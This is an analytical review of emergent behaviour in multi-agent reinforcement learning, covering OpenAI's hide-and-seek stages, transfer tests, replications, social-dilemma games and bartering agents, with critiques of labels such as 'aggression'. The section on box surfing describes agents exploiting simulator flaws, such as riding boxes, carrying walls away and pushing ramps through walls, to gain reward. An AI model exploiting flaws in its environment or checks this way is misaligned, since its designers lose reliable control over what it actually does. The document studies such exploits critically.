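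The same could be true of the swirl. In a walled arena, the researchers altered each prey's observations so that the nearest predator always appeared to be at the prey's own position. The prey could no longer tell which direction that predator was in, but they still circled without hitting the walls. The critic's estimates of future reward were also lower near the walls. These results, along with Li and colleagues' finding that the swirl needs a wall penalty, suggest that prey circle mainly to avoid the walls. Because every prey observes its own position in the arena, the network could have learned one circular route. Testing a single prey in an otherwise empty arena would help to settle this. If it traced the same circle, the swirl would need no coordination between the prey.

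## Hide-and-seek: six stages of strategy and the attempts to measure them

The predators and prey in these pursuit games could do little except move. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents that could also rearrange the objects around them, and these agents became the field's most famous example of emergent behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described six stages of strategy and counter-strategy in a game of hide-and-seek whose main reward was not for using objects. They then tried to measure what the agents had learned, with mixed results.

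### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, rooms, movable boxes and ramps. The layout changes between episodes. Agents can move, turn, grab and drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the preparation phase, which is the first 40 per cent of the episode, no agent receives a reward and the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the room.

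After that, each hider receives 1 point on every step when all the hiders are out of sight, and loses 1 point on every step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' reward is the opposite. The only other term is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing directly for moving a box.

Each agent chose its own actions, using its memory and a view limited to what was in front of it and not hidden by an obstacle. The teams learned through self-play with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. As with the MADDPG predators, the part of the system that judged actions during training had information that the agents lacked.

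### Six stages

The stages appeared in this order:

1. Running and chasing. Seekers learned to pursue hiders, and hiders learned to run. A seeker that keeps up has a hider in view most of the time, so hiders gain from anything that blocks the view.
2. Fort building, after about 25 million episodes. Hiders used the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them. Chasing now earned the seekers little, because they could neither see into a fort nor move its walls.
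3. Ramp use, after about 100 million episodes. Seekers pushed a ramp against the fort and climbed in, so a locked fort no longer protected the hiders.
4. Ramp defence, about 10 million episodes later. Hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building. The seekers then had no ramp they could move.
5. Box surfing, after about 380 million episodes in total. Seekers brought an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the fort. Any box that the hiders had left unlocked was now a danger to them.
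6. Surf defence, later still. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their fort.

Earlier in the same year, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had named this kind of process an autocurriculum, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. An autocurriculum is a series of problems that arises as agents adapt to one another, without a teacher to arrange it. The paper describes a solitaire game in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once a learner finds the solution, which is to line the edge, it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones, the game resembles Go, and every good strategy by one player creates a new problem for the other.

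The order of the stages is only weak evidence for this account. It fits, since a seeker has little use for a ramp until the hiders shut themselves in, but difficult skills take longer to learn against any opponent. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) describes a simpler version of the game in which one seeker had to use a ramp to reach a hider that never moved. With a training method that chose starting positions to suit the learner, the seeker succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time after 25 million steps, averaged over three seeds. The other methods tested reached between 6 and 77 per cent. Seekers can therefore learn to use ramps without an opponent that adapts, provided that a hider is behind a wall and something supplies a suitable series of easier problems, as competition may have done in OpenAI's game.

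Locking the ramps is a "counter-strategy" to the seekers the hiders met in training, not to the ones in the current episode. Hiders lock the ramps during the preparation phase, when the seekers are standing still and have given no sign of what they can do. If someone froze the hiders' policy and matched it with seekers that had never learned to climb, the hiders would presumably lock the ramps anyway. Grupen's blind pursuers had likewise adjusted to one another during training and could not do so during the hunt.

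### How much the sequence depended on the set-up

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing appeared only after about 270 million more episodes, so a team with less patience or a smaller budget would have reported only four stages. There may be a seventh stage that would appear only with longer training than anyone has tried.

Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, also mattered. OpenAI reports in a blog post that agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted, whereas agents trained with larger batches did. The reward and the simulator were the same, so if a behaviour doesn't appear in a small experiment, that is poor evidence that the game does not favour it.

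Baker and colleagues also reduced the randomness of the training worlds, which could vary in team size, the number and shapes of the boxes, starting positions and walls. Fewer of the six stages generally appeared when less of this varied. Some hiders settled on cruder strategies, such as running away while holding a box as a movable shield.

This result shows that competition alone did not produce the six stages, because the same competition produced fewer of them in a more uniform world. It also makes the forts in the full game more convincing as adaptive behaviour. A hider, unlike the foragers on the grid, needs a policy that depends on where the walls and boxes are, because they change places every time.

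### Tying the story to numbers

The names of the stages come from people watching the agents play. To support them, Baker and colleagues measured how far boxes and ramps had moved, and how many of each the agents had locked, at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the episode. They plotted these figures over training for three seeds. Such event counts, which researchers had already used in simulated social dilemmas, at least let a reader check the account of the stages against more than selected videos. For example, when the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during the preparation phase.

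Recording the preparation phase separately was a good choice because seekers cannot move during it, so any movement or locking must be the hiders' work. Figures for the whole episode combine both teams' actions. For example, total ramp movement increases both when a seeker pushes a ramp towards a fort and when a hider drags one away, although these actions serve opposite purposes.

The same records gave some evidence about teamwork. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. This fits the division of labour that Baker and colleagues saw in the videos, where each hider fetched its own box. It does not establish that the hiders divided the work, because two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. A useful null model would be a team of hiders that had each trained alone. The gain is also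 small for a team three times the size, which may be partly because the number of boxes is limited.

OpenAI's researchers were frank about the limits of every number available to them. They had three main complaints:

- Reward is ambiguous when both sides are learning. Like the win rate between Singh's tile painters, it can stay level whether both sides are changing or neither is.
- Ratings such as Elo can show that a new policy beats an older one. They cannot show whether it wins through a new skill or because it has become better at an old one.
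- Counts of events leave out whatever the researcher did not think to count. The total distance that an object moved, for instance, does not include the direction. As simulated worlds grow, it also becomes harder and more expensive to design enough of these measures.

Baker and colleagues add that a team can learn a new skill without its reward rising. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking every box. This makes it harder to claim that locking all the boxes raised the hiders' return. It may well have done so compared with leaving them unlocked against the same seekers, but the training curve also reflects the seekers' progress. Measuring the benefit would require stopping some of the frozen hiders from locking the spare boxes and seeing how much reward they lost.

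In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained a network that recovered something like the stages without seeing their names. They took four policies that OpenAI had released with the labels "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense", recorded 100 episodes of each with two hiders and two seekers, and shuffled the recordings. The network learned to compress each recording into a short list of numbers from which it could predict the agents' actions. Recordings of similar play ended up close together, and the clusters corresponded well to OpenAI's labels. Fort building lay slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use did, perhaps because the seekers struggle to find the hiders in both fort building and ramp defence.

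This is stronger evidence that the four policies behave differently than that the labels correctly describe how they differ. Each label belonged to a single saved policy, so any difference between the policies, even a trivial habit of movement, could have helped to separate the clusters. A harder test would use several policies from each stage, taken from different seeds. The program would then have to group them by strategy despite other differences between runs.

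### Riding on a box

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If a seeker stands on a box, grabs it and applies this force, the box moves with it. A person standing on a crate could not do this because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

By the definitions used so far, box surfing is still an adaptive strategy. It depends on where the locked ramps, the loose boxes and the fort are, and it helps the seekers by taking them to hiders they could not otherwise see. If it were an artefact, they would slide about on boxes whether or not it helped them. The seekers learned to exploit the flaw in the simulator because doing so earned them reward.

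The flaw does limit how far the finding extends. Seekers in this simulator learned to get into forts by riding on boxes, but almost no physical robot would learn to do so. Surf defence is similarly limited, because hiders would waste their preparation time locking every spare box if nobody could ride one. Two of the six stages therefore depend on a programming accident. If someone changed the simulator so that agents could push themselves only while touching the ground, both should disappear on retraining, while the first four stages should survive.

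*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes other flaws that the agents found. In early versions of the game, the playing area had no boundary, and hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. OpenAI's researchers stopped this by enclosing the area and adding the penalty for leaving it. In another case, hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

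Hiders get the same reward for pushing a ramp through a wall as for locking it at the edge of the play area, because either way the seekers cannot use it. Yet ramp defence is one of the six stages, while pushing the ramp through the wall is classed as a bug. This distinction depends on the designers' intentions, which the agents cannot observe. The designers provided locks but did not mean ramps to pass through walls. OpenAI did not apply the distinction strictly, since it counts box surfing as a stage even though the designers had not foreseen that either. The behaviours were real, but the number six is partly an editorial judgement.

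### Five tests outside the game

Since no measure from the game itself was satisfactory, Baker and colleagues proposed testing the agents on other tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same kind of world and compared them with two baselines, one that started from scratch and one that had first practised exploration, with a reward for reaching situations it had rarely met. If hide-and-seek had taught the agents something general about objects, they should learn the new tasks faster or do them better than the baselines.

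| Task | What the agent had to do | Result after hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide behind screens to the left and right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration baseline |
| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
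| Construction from blueprint | Move boxes onto marked places | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but learned more slowly |

The last row shows that hide-and-seek agents, although famous for building shelters, learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than agents that had never handled boxes.

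The agents did build forts, in changing layouts, and the seekers had to learn to climb before they could get in. Further training can be slow for reasons unrelated to skill. A trained network explores fewer alternatives than a randomly initialised one, and it must first lose habits that the new task does not reward, such as hurrying to finish before the seekers can move. But the result does count against saying that the agents "learned construction", if that means an ability they can apply to a new purpose. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that they learned to build forts in hide-and-seek.

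OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were "entangled". A person who can build a wall around one object can build it around another, because they can separate the building from the reason for it. In the network, dragging a box into a gap may depend on the presence of teammates, the time left and the hiders' own position, leaving no separate building skill to reuse in a new task. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents did better on three tasks because they could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, whereas the other two required reusing skills.

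This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. One of the three successes, the blueprint task, also involves moving boxes accurately, and once the results are in, one can attribute almost any gain to either perception or skill. It would help to keep the network's perceptual layers, reset the layers that choose actions, and see whether the gains remained. OpenAI also says in its post that the agents are known to have the latent skill of moving objects precisely, because people have watched them do it. That is good evidence of what the agents do in the game, but the transfer tests were supposed to find out whether there is a separable skill behind it.

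Baker and colleagues also ran the five tests on policies saved during each of the six stages, which is more informative than the final scores. Later policies did better on the tasks that required an agent to find its way and remember places. Performance on the two building tasks was unrelated to the stage, and performance on object counting rose and fell. If fort building had given the agents a general ability to construct things, policies saved after the second stage should have done better on the building tasks. Memory for places is the only one of these abilities that seems to have improved steadily over the stages.

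### Do the agents know that hidden things still exist?

Baker and colleagues meant the counting task to test object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. But the task also required agents to keep a tally of boxes on two sides, and an agent could keep track of a seeker behind a wall without being able to do that. The weak score therefore does little to refute a claim of object permanence, though it doesn't support one either.

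Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, tested the idea more directly in a related game, in which one agent hides an object in a realistic simulated house and another looks for it. They used a probe, as researchers also did with Capture the Flag agents, to try to read a moving object's position from the agent's memory after the object was completely out of view. The probe was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the best alternative network.

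They also tested behaviour by letting a seeker see an object, forcing it to turn away, making the object vanish, and checking whether the seeker turned back. The seeker's log-odds of turning back were 0.08 higher than a control agent's, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. If the control turned back half the time, the seeker would do so about 52 per cent of the time. Still, the design suits the claim better than object counting does, because it changes only what the agent has seen and records what it then does.

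### Later versions of the game

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the first four stages in *SRL*. Using their own training system with the same environment, network and settings, they observed chasing, box locking, ramp use and ramp locking in the same order. Their fastest version reached the fourth stage up to five times as quickly as OpenAI's, and also reached it on a map twice the size. They do not report box surfing, and the replication was not fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both studies. Their result shows that the sequence did not depend on OpenAI's private training software, but it may still depend on the physics of the simulated world, which was the same in both studies.

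*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes the same four stages in a smaller version of the game, with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The sequence up to ramp defence evidently does not need large teams or many objects.

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) gives weaker support. It used agents that could fly, and reports that hiders learned to build forts after 2.3 million steps, compared with about 25 million in the original. The two numbers are not comparable, because the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, which come to about 6 billion steps. Kamal and colleagues also rewarded hiders for blocking a door or window, so the forts were not emergent behaviour. They raised the difficulty by hand through four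 levels, and without these levels the hiders only ran away. There were no ramps, since flying agents do not need them, and the study counts flying in through a window as "ramp use", so the label covers any way of getting into the room.

The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), replaced the whole learning process. It used a pretrained AI model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools. One hider prepared the scene, and then one seeker took over. The agents saw the world as generated video and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they added written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. Hiders were using panels as shelter by round 4, and seekers were carrying ramps to walls and climbing over by round 10.

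In its abstract, *AgentGarten* compares these few rounds with the millions of episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning and calls the difference a substantial gain in learning efficiency. The body of the paper cautions that the figures do not give a direct ratio, because the 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover what a ramp was for. OpenAI's experiment is also famous, and the model's training data may well have included accounts of it. A seeker that fetches a ramp could therefore be working out a solution from what it sees, or carrying out one it already knows. One way to find out would be to give the agents objects whose uses no published account describes.

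## Social dilemmas and barter: when agents are called aggressive, cooperative or commercial

Names such as "fort building" describe what happens to objects, and anyone can check them against a recording. Other researchers name learned behaviour after things people do to one another. In three studies from DeepMind, an AI company in London, researchers described simulated agents as becoming aggressive, cooperating, keeping the peace or bartering. These words come from psychology and economics, and they suggest why the agents act as well as what they do.

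### Firing at a rival, hunting with a partner

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two games on a grid. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears for a set number of steps. A hit earns neither agent any points, so firing helps the shooter only by giving it some time alone with the apples.

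In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance of the prey (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is higher if both wolves are there. A wolf can therefore hunt alone or with its partner.

The agents learned separately by Q-learning, each with its own small neural network. Leibo and colleagues trained them under many settings and recorded one number for each game. For Gathering it was the beam-use rate, which is the number of shots divided by the time that both agents were in play. For Wolfpack it was the average number of wolves inside the capture radius at each capture. Four factors mattered:

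- Scarcity. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly, and when a hit removed the rival for longer.
- Group reward. A larger bonus for joint captures brought more wolves to each capture, and so did a wider capture radius. Some pairs met up before hunting. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.
- Discounting. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more in Gathering and hunted alone more in Wolfpack. Removing a rival pays off only over the following steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its value, but with a factor of 0.9 it keeps only 12 per cent. This does not explain the result in Wolfpack, where waiting for a partner also delays the reward.
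- Network size. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the harder behaviour needs the larger network. To hit a rival, an agent has to take account of where the rival is, whereas it can pick apples almost without regard to anyone else. In Wolfpack, joint hunting is the behaviour that depends on the other agent.

The network-size result is weak, indirect evidence that firing and joint hunting depend on the other agent, because larger networks may be better at learning any behaviour that earns reward. A more direct test for firing would be to freeze a trained policy, move the rival during play, and check whether the agent's shots follow the rival.

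With a wider capture radius, more wolves count as present even if they move exactly as before, so part of that increase may come from the measure itself. The beam-use rate includes shots that miss, so an agent that fires at empty squares scores the same as one that pursues its rival. An agent also gives up less by firing when apples are scarce, because it often has nothing to collect. For comparison, an agent that chose at random among the game's eight actions would fire on 12.5 per cent of its steps.

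### Greed and fear by subtraction

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each has some reason not to. In a game with two players and two choices, four payoffs define it:

- R, what each player gets if both cooperate
- P, what each gets if both defect
- S, what a cooperator gets from a partner who defects
- T, what a defector gets from a partner who cooperates

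The game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R, P > S or both. The condition T > R is called "greed" because a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. The condition P > S is called "fear" because a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too.

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues print, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The first three conditions hold, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. Greed is T − R = 1 and fear is P − S = 1, so players have both reasons to defect. Their other two examples also meet the first three conditions, but each gives players only one of these reasons.

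| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

No single step in Gathering amounts to cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues applied the labels to whole policies. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if its policies, sorted in this way, produce payoffs that meet the conditions. The procedure for Gathering had four steps:

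1. Train some agents with plentiful apples and short removals, and label their policies cooperative. Train others with scarce apples and long removals, and label theirs defecting.
2. Choose a setting of the game, let two of these policies play an episode, and record what each earns.
3. Repeat with other pairs until the average for each combination settles. The averages are R, S, T and P, and together they form an empirical payoff matrix.
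4. Check the matrix against the conditions.

In Gathering, most of the settings that passed were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take every apple. Leibo and colleagues attribute the fear to the fact that when both agents fire, they take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone, while an agent that never fires gets none. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, and some settings of both games produced no dilemma at all.

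The matrix shows that the "defecting" policies did better against cooperative ones, but it doesn't show that the beam was the reason. These policies had trained where apples were scarce, so they may also have become quicker at reaching apples. Disabling the beam in a frozen defecting policy would show how much of its advantage came from firing. The matrix also presents a choice between cooperative and defecting policies, but the agents chose only single moves. The researchers calculated greed and fear afterwards as differences between averages.

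### A shared orchard and four ways to score it

Both games had two main players, whereas Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve learners in one orchard. On each step, the chance that a missing apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares. It is 10 per cent with more than four, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none, so agents that strip a patch bare lose it for the rest of the episode. Agents again have a beam, which removes anyone it hits for 25 steps.

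An agent's own return says little about the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. For N agents, an episode of T steps and a return of Rᵢ for agent i, they are:

- Efficiency, U = Σ Rᵢ / T, the group's reward per step. (The text calls it an average over players, but the formula divides by time.)
- Equality, E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σ Rᵢ), which is 1 if all agents earn the same.
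- Sustainability, S = Σ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average step on which agent i collects a reward.
- Peace, P = (NT − steps spent in time-out) / T, the average number of agents in play.

Suppose three agents play for 10 steps and an apple is worth 1 point. In group A, each agent collects an apple on steps 2, 4, 8 and 10, and nobody fires. In group B, one agent collects an apple on each of the first eight steps. The other two each collect an apple on steps 1 and 2 only, and later spend five steps in time-out.

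Both groups earn 12 points. The returns in group B are 8, 2 and 2. The differences between them, counted in both directions, add up to 24, so E = 1 − 24/(2 × 3 × 12) = 0.67. The average collection times are 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so S = 2.5. Peace is (30 − 10)/10 = 2.

| | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Group B | 1.2 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2 |

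Total reward alone would not show any of these differences. Still, the metrics' names are broader than what their formulas measure. Sustainability measures how late the agents collect apples, so a group that ignored the orchard until the last few steps and then stripped it would score high. Equality cannot fall below 1/N, even if one agent takes everything, which complicates comparisons between groups of different sizes.

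In the experiment, training passed through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked what they found, the orchard stayed healthy, and efficiency was near its peak. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they ate every apple by the middle of an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to tag one another, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were plentiful. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

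Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the removals, since apples have time to grow back when fewer agents are harvesting. When they retrained the agents without the beam, sustainability ended much lower. This is good evidence that tagging protected the orchard, but not that the agents tagged in order to protect it or that it mattered whom they tagged. One could test whether the choice of target mattered by removing agents at random, equally often and for equally long. If the apples recovered just as well, the smaller population would fully explain the recovery.

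The scores at the start of training are also easy to misread. Sustainability was high then because the agents were bad at finding apples, not because they showed restraint. Peace rose during the first phase as the agents found no benefit in firing at random and stopped.

Another experiment gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. This agent stayed in a smaller part of the map and collected more than the rest, which Perolat and colleagues describe as taking over a territory. An agent might also stay in one place because apples are plentiful there. To vary how easily agents could keep others out, a further test used three maps with the same apples in the same places and different walls around four regions. Rewards were more unequal when each region had a single entrance, which makes exclusion more plausible.

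The researchers also compared policies that tagged with policies that did not, in groups with different mixes of the two. Late in training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger in every mix, so each agent had a reason to tag. However, the average reward was highest when seven players did not tag. Some tagging helped the group, but universal tagging was too much, which the word "conflict" hardly suggests.

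### Fruit Market: a label that could fail

"Trade" is also a word from social science, but economists have a theory of how trade responds to changing conditions, so an experiment can show if the label is wrong. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) used this theory to examine what their agents had learned.

Ten agents share a map of apple and banana trees. Five are Apple Farmers, which harvest a ripe apple tree immediately but have only a 5 per cent chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They get 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The five Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. Every agent loses a quarter of a point for each square it moves. An agent that has not eaten for 30 steps also loses a point per step until it eats.

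A player can advertise any of 18 offers, each giving one to three of one fruit for one to three of the other. When two nearby players make compatible offers, the simulator swaps the fruit. It favours the more generous offers, so a seller can get ahead of its competitors by asking for less. The agents had separate networks and trained for about 800,000 episodes each.

The agents learned to trade. Apple Farmers produced apples and ate bananas in numbers they could hardly have obtained otherwise. Agents came to trade one apple for one banana when there were equal numbers of apple and banana trees, and three apples for two bananas when there were twice as many apple trees. The rewards did not fix these exchange rates, because even the worst available trade gave an agent more reward than eating its own produce.

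Johanson and colleagues then changed the conditions and trained a new population each time. Basic theory predicts that a plentiful good becomes cheaper, and that a higher price encourages production.

| Change | Effect on the price of apples | Effect on apple production |
|---|---|---|
| More apple trees (from 0.2 to 5 times the usual number) | Fell, as predicted | Rose, which would happen even without trade |
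| More banana trees (same range) | Rose, as predicted | Rose only slightly |
| Higher reward to everyone for eating apples | Rose | Hardly changed |
| Higher reward to Banana Farmers only | No effect above the usual reward; lower rewards cut the price | Hardly changed |

The agents' prices evidently followed the amount of fruit on the map more closely than the fruit's value to those who ate it. A simpler explanation than bargaining is possible. A player can advertise only what it is carrying, so a farmer with one banana cannot offer two. When bananas are rare, even players that chose their offers at random would tend to give few bananas for each apple. Random traders would therefore be a useful null model. The reward changes are a better test of pricing because they do not change the trees, and the agents did less well on that test.

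Production was easier to change when the researchers set the price themselves. They placed a trading post on the map that bought and sold apples at a fixed rate. The agents adopted this rate and produced more apples when apples were worth more. Production rose more smoothly with the price when agents lost a full point for each square they moved, because a distant apple was then worth fetching only at a good price. With this penalty but no trading post, the agents hardly traded.

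The most elaborate behaviour appeared on a map with three regions, separated by walls that agents could trade across but not pass through. Apples were plentiful on one side and bananas on the other, and each fruit traded for less where it was plentiful. When the middle region had only a quarter of its usual trees, four of its eight agents became what Johanson and colleagues call merchants. They bought about half of the fruit they were skilled at producing and sold it across the opposite wall. These agents earned 22 per cent more than other Apple Farmers in the region and 32 per cent more than other Banana Farmers. They may also have differed from those agents in other skills, so trading may not explain the whole gap. Blocking a merchant's purchases would show how much they contributed to its earnings.

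### Where trade did not appear

Small changes to the game or the learner stopped the agents from trading. The most surprising was the removal of the hunger penalty. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, but agents trained without it made almost no exchanges. They ate their fruit as soon as they had it and concentrated on producing what they liked to eat, so they had little to offer and no chance to discover that offering fruit could increase their reward. When the researchers let each farmer harvest only one of the two fruits, trade returned without the penalty, though it took longer to emerge. Trade would have increased the agents' reward in all of these conditions, so its absence showed only that they had not discovered it, much as small training batches kept hiders from discovering ramp defence.

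A2C, an older learning algorithm, also failed. Only eight of 16 agents ever scored above −970 points, the score for standing still throughout. With the better algorithm, the researchers replaced the offers with simpler actions, such as dropping fruit on the ground or giving it to the nearest player. The agents stopped using these actions almost at once. A player that gives something away has no guarantee of getting anything back, and one that drops an apple can immediately pick it up and eat it.

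When the simulator instead swapped fruit only between exactly matching offers, four of 14 populations traded little or not at all. Prices often stayed at one for one, and in two cases apples became cheaper when bananas were plentiful, the opposite of what theory predicts. Because the same carrying limits applied, these results count against the idea that the limits alone produced the earlier prices. They also show how much those sensible prices depended on a matching rule that rewarded generous offers.

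In another version, players could accept an offer directly. In all 14 populations, one kind of farmer made all the offers and the other kind only accepted them. Accepting is easier to learn than making offers, but the prices favoured the farmers who made the offers.

"Bartering" suggests haggling as well as exchange. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the Fruit Market agents as lowering their prices when they meet others with counter-offers. But the price changes that Johanson and colleagues plotted happened over tens of thousands of training episodes. The plots would look the same if every agent repeated one fixed offer throughout each episode and training slowly changed that offer. Showing haggling would require giving a frozen agent a different counter-offer and checking whether it changed its own offer in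 response.

### Does firing the beam mean aggression?

Critics have long worried that such names imply too much. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND and GOAL, names that a programmer might give to parts of a program without evidence that they fit. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina urged similar caution about rich psychological terms in a 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

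Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal in Gathering the "conflict-cost", although a longer removal benefits the agent that fires. They explain the bonus in Wolfpack by saying that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers, but the rules they describe contain only a higher reward for joint captures. The data consist of payoffs and shots, but the words "greed", "fear" and "aggressive" may lead readers to picture agents with motives.

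Aggressiveness is defined as the rate of beam use, greed as T − R, and peace as the average number of agents in play. Replacing these words with their definitions would not change any result. Leibo and colleagues say that their agents have no internal variables for psychological factors such as trust, and that the model covers only cooperation by habit.

This reply is sound as long as nobody draws a conclusion that depends on the ordinary meaning of the word. If the beam in Gathering made apples grow faster instead of removing the rival, and brought the shooter just as much extra reward, agents would presumably learn to fire it just as often. The beam-use rate would be the same, but nobody would call it a measure of aggression. The word "aggression" implies that the action is directed at another agent and harms it, which the rate doesn't measure.

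Firing does harm the rival, which loses time to collect apples. A count of shots cannot show whether agents direct them at the rival, but one could check how many are fired with the rival in line, and whether that number falls when the rival is hidden from the agent's view. Even a clear result would establish only that the agents target competitors. Aggression usually also involves wanting to hurt or intimidate someone, and an agent with that aim should sometimes fire when it gains no apples by doing so. The existing results suggest that the agents lack this aim, because they learned to fire less where apples were plentiful and firing gained them less.

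The evidence therefore fits an action that earned reward. "Competitive" would be a fair description of it, but "aggressive" goes too far. In the orchard even "competitive" is incomplete, because many agents repeating the same action left more apples for everyone, and someone could have used the same data to call it "rationing".

The choice of word matters most when researchers apply the results to people. Leibo and colleagues suggest that models like theirs could inform policy on real social dilemmas. Their finding that scarcity leads agents to fire more often might carry over to human conflicts that are mainly about material gain. It is of little use for understanding conflicts driven by anger, revenge or status, because the model leaves these motives out. The word "aggression" covers both kinds of conflict, so it can obscure this difference.

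### Measuring cooperation as a response

"Cooperative" raises the same problem, since an agent that always cooperates and one that returns favours can behave identically for as long as their partners cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use a measure that separates them. They study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit b. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. The degree of reciprocity is the difference:

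r = p − q.

Unconditional cooperation has p = q = 1, so r = 0. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0, so r = 1. The value of r measures how much an agent's response changes when we intervene to change its partner's last move.

A partner's reciprocity r also determines whether a player gains by cooperating more. Suppose the player raises its long-run rate of cooperation by a small amount. Each extra cooperative act reduces its payoff by c, and the partner responds with r extra acts, which add br. The player therefore gains only if r exceeds c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, r must exceed 0.5.

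Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with random starting strategies. Each player repeatedly adjusted its probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated or defected, in the direction that would most increase its average payoff against the whole population. When all players learned at the same rate, they all ended up always defecting. When their rates differed but had the same average, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat, which cooperates after almost every cooperation and after about half of all defections.

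The difference arose early. Players of every kind soon stopped forgiving defections, but in the mixed population the slow learners still had a high p at that point, so they returned enough cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile for the others. The final behaviour is an adaptive strategy, but whether it appeared depended on the spread of learning rates, which is not part of the game.

Exploration can have a similar effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' choices also improve or damage their environment, in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. Moderate exploration removed the outcome in which both players defect, provided that they gave enough weight to future rewards. In Gathering, by contrast, giving more weight to the future led to more firing. The effect of patience on cooperation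 depends on whether the delayed benefit comes from preserving something shared or from getting rid of a rival.

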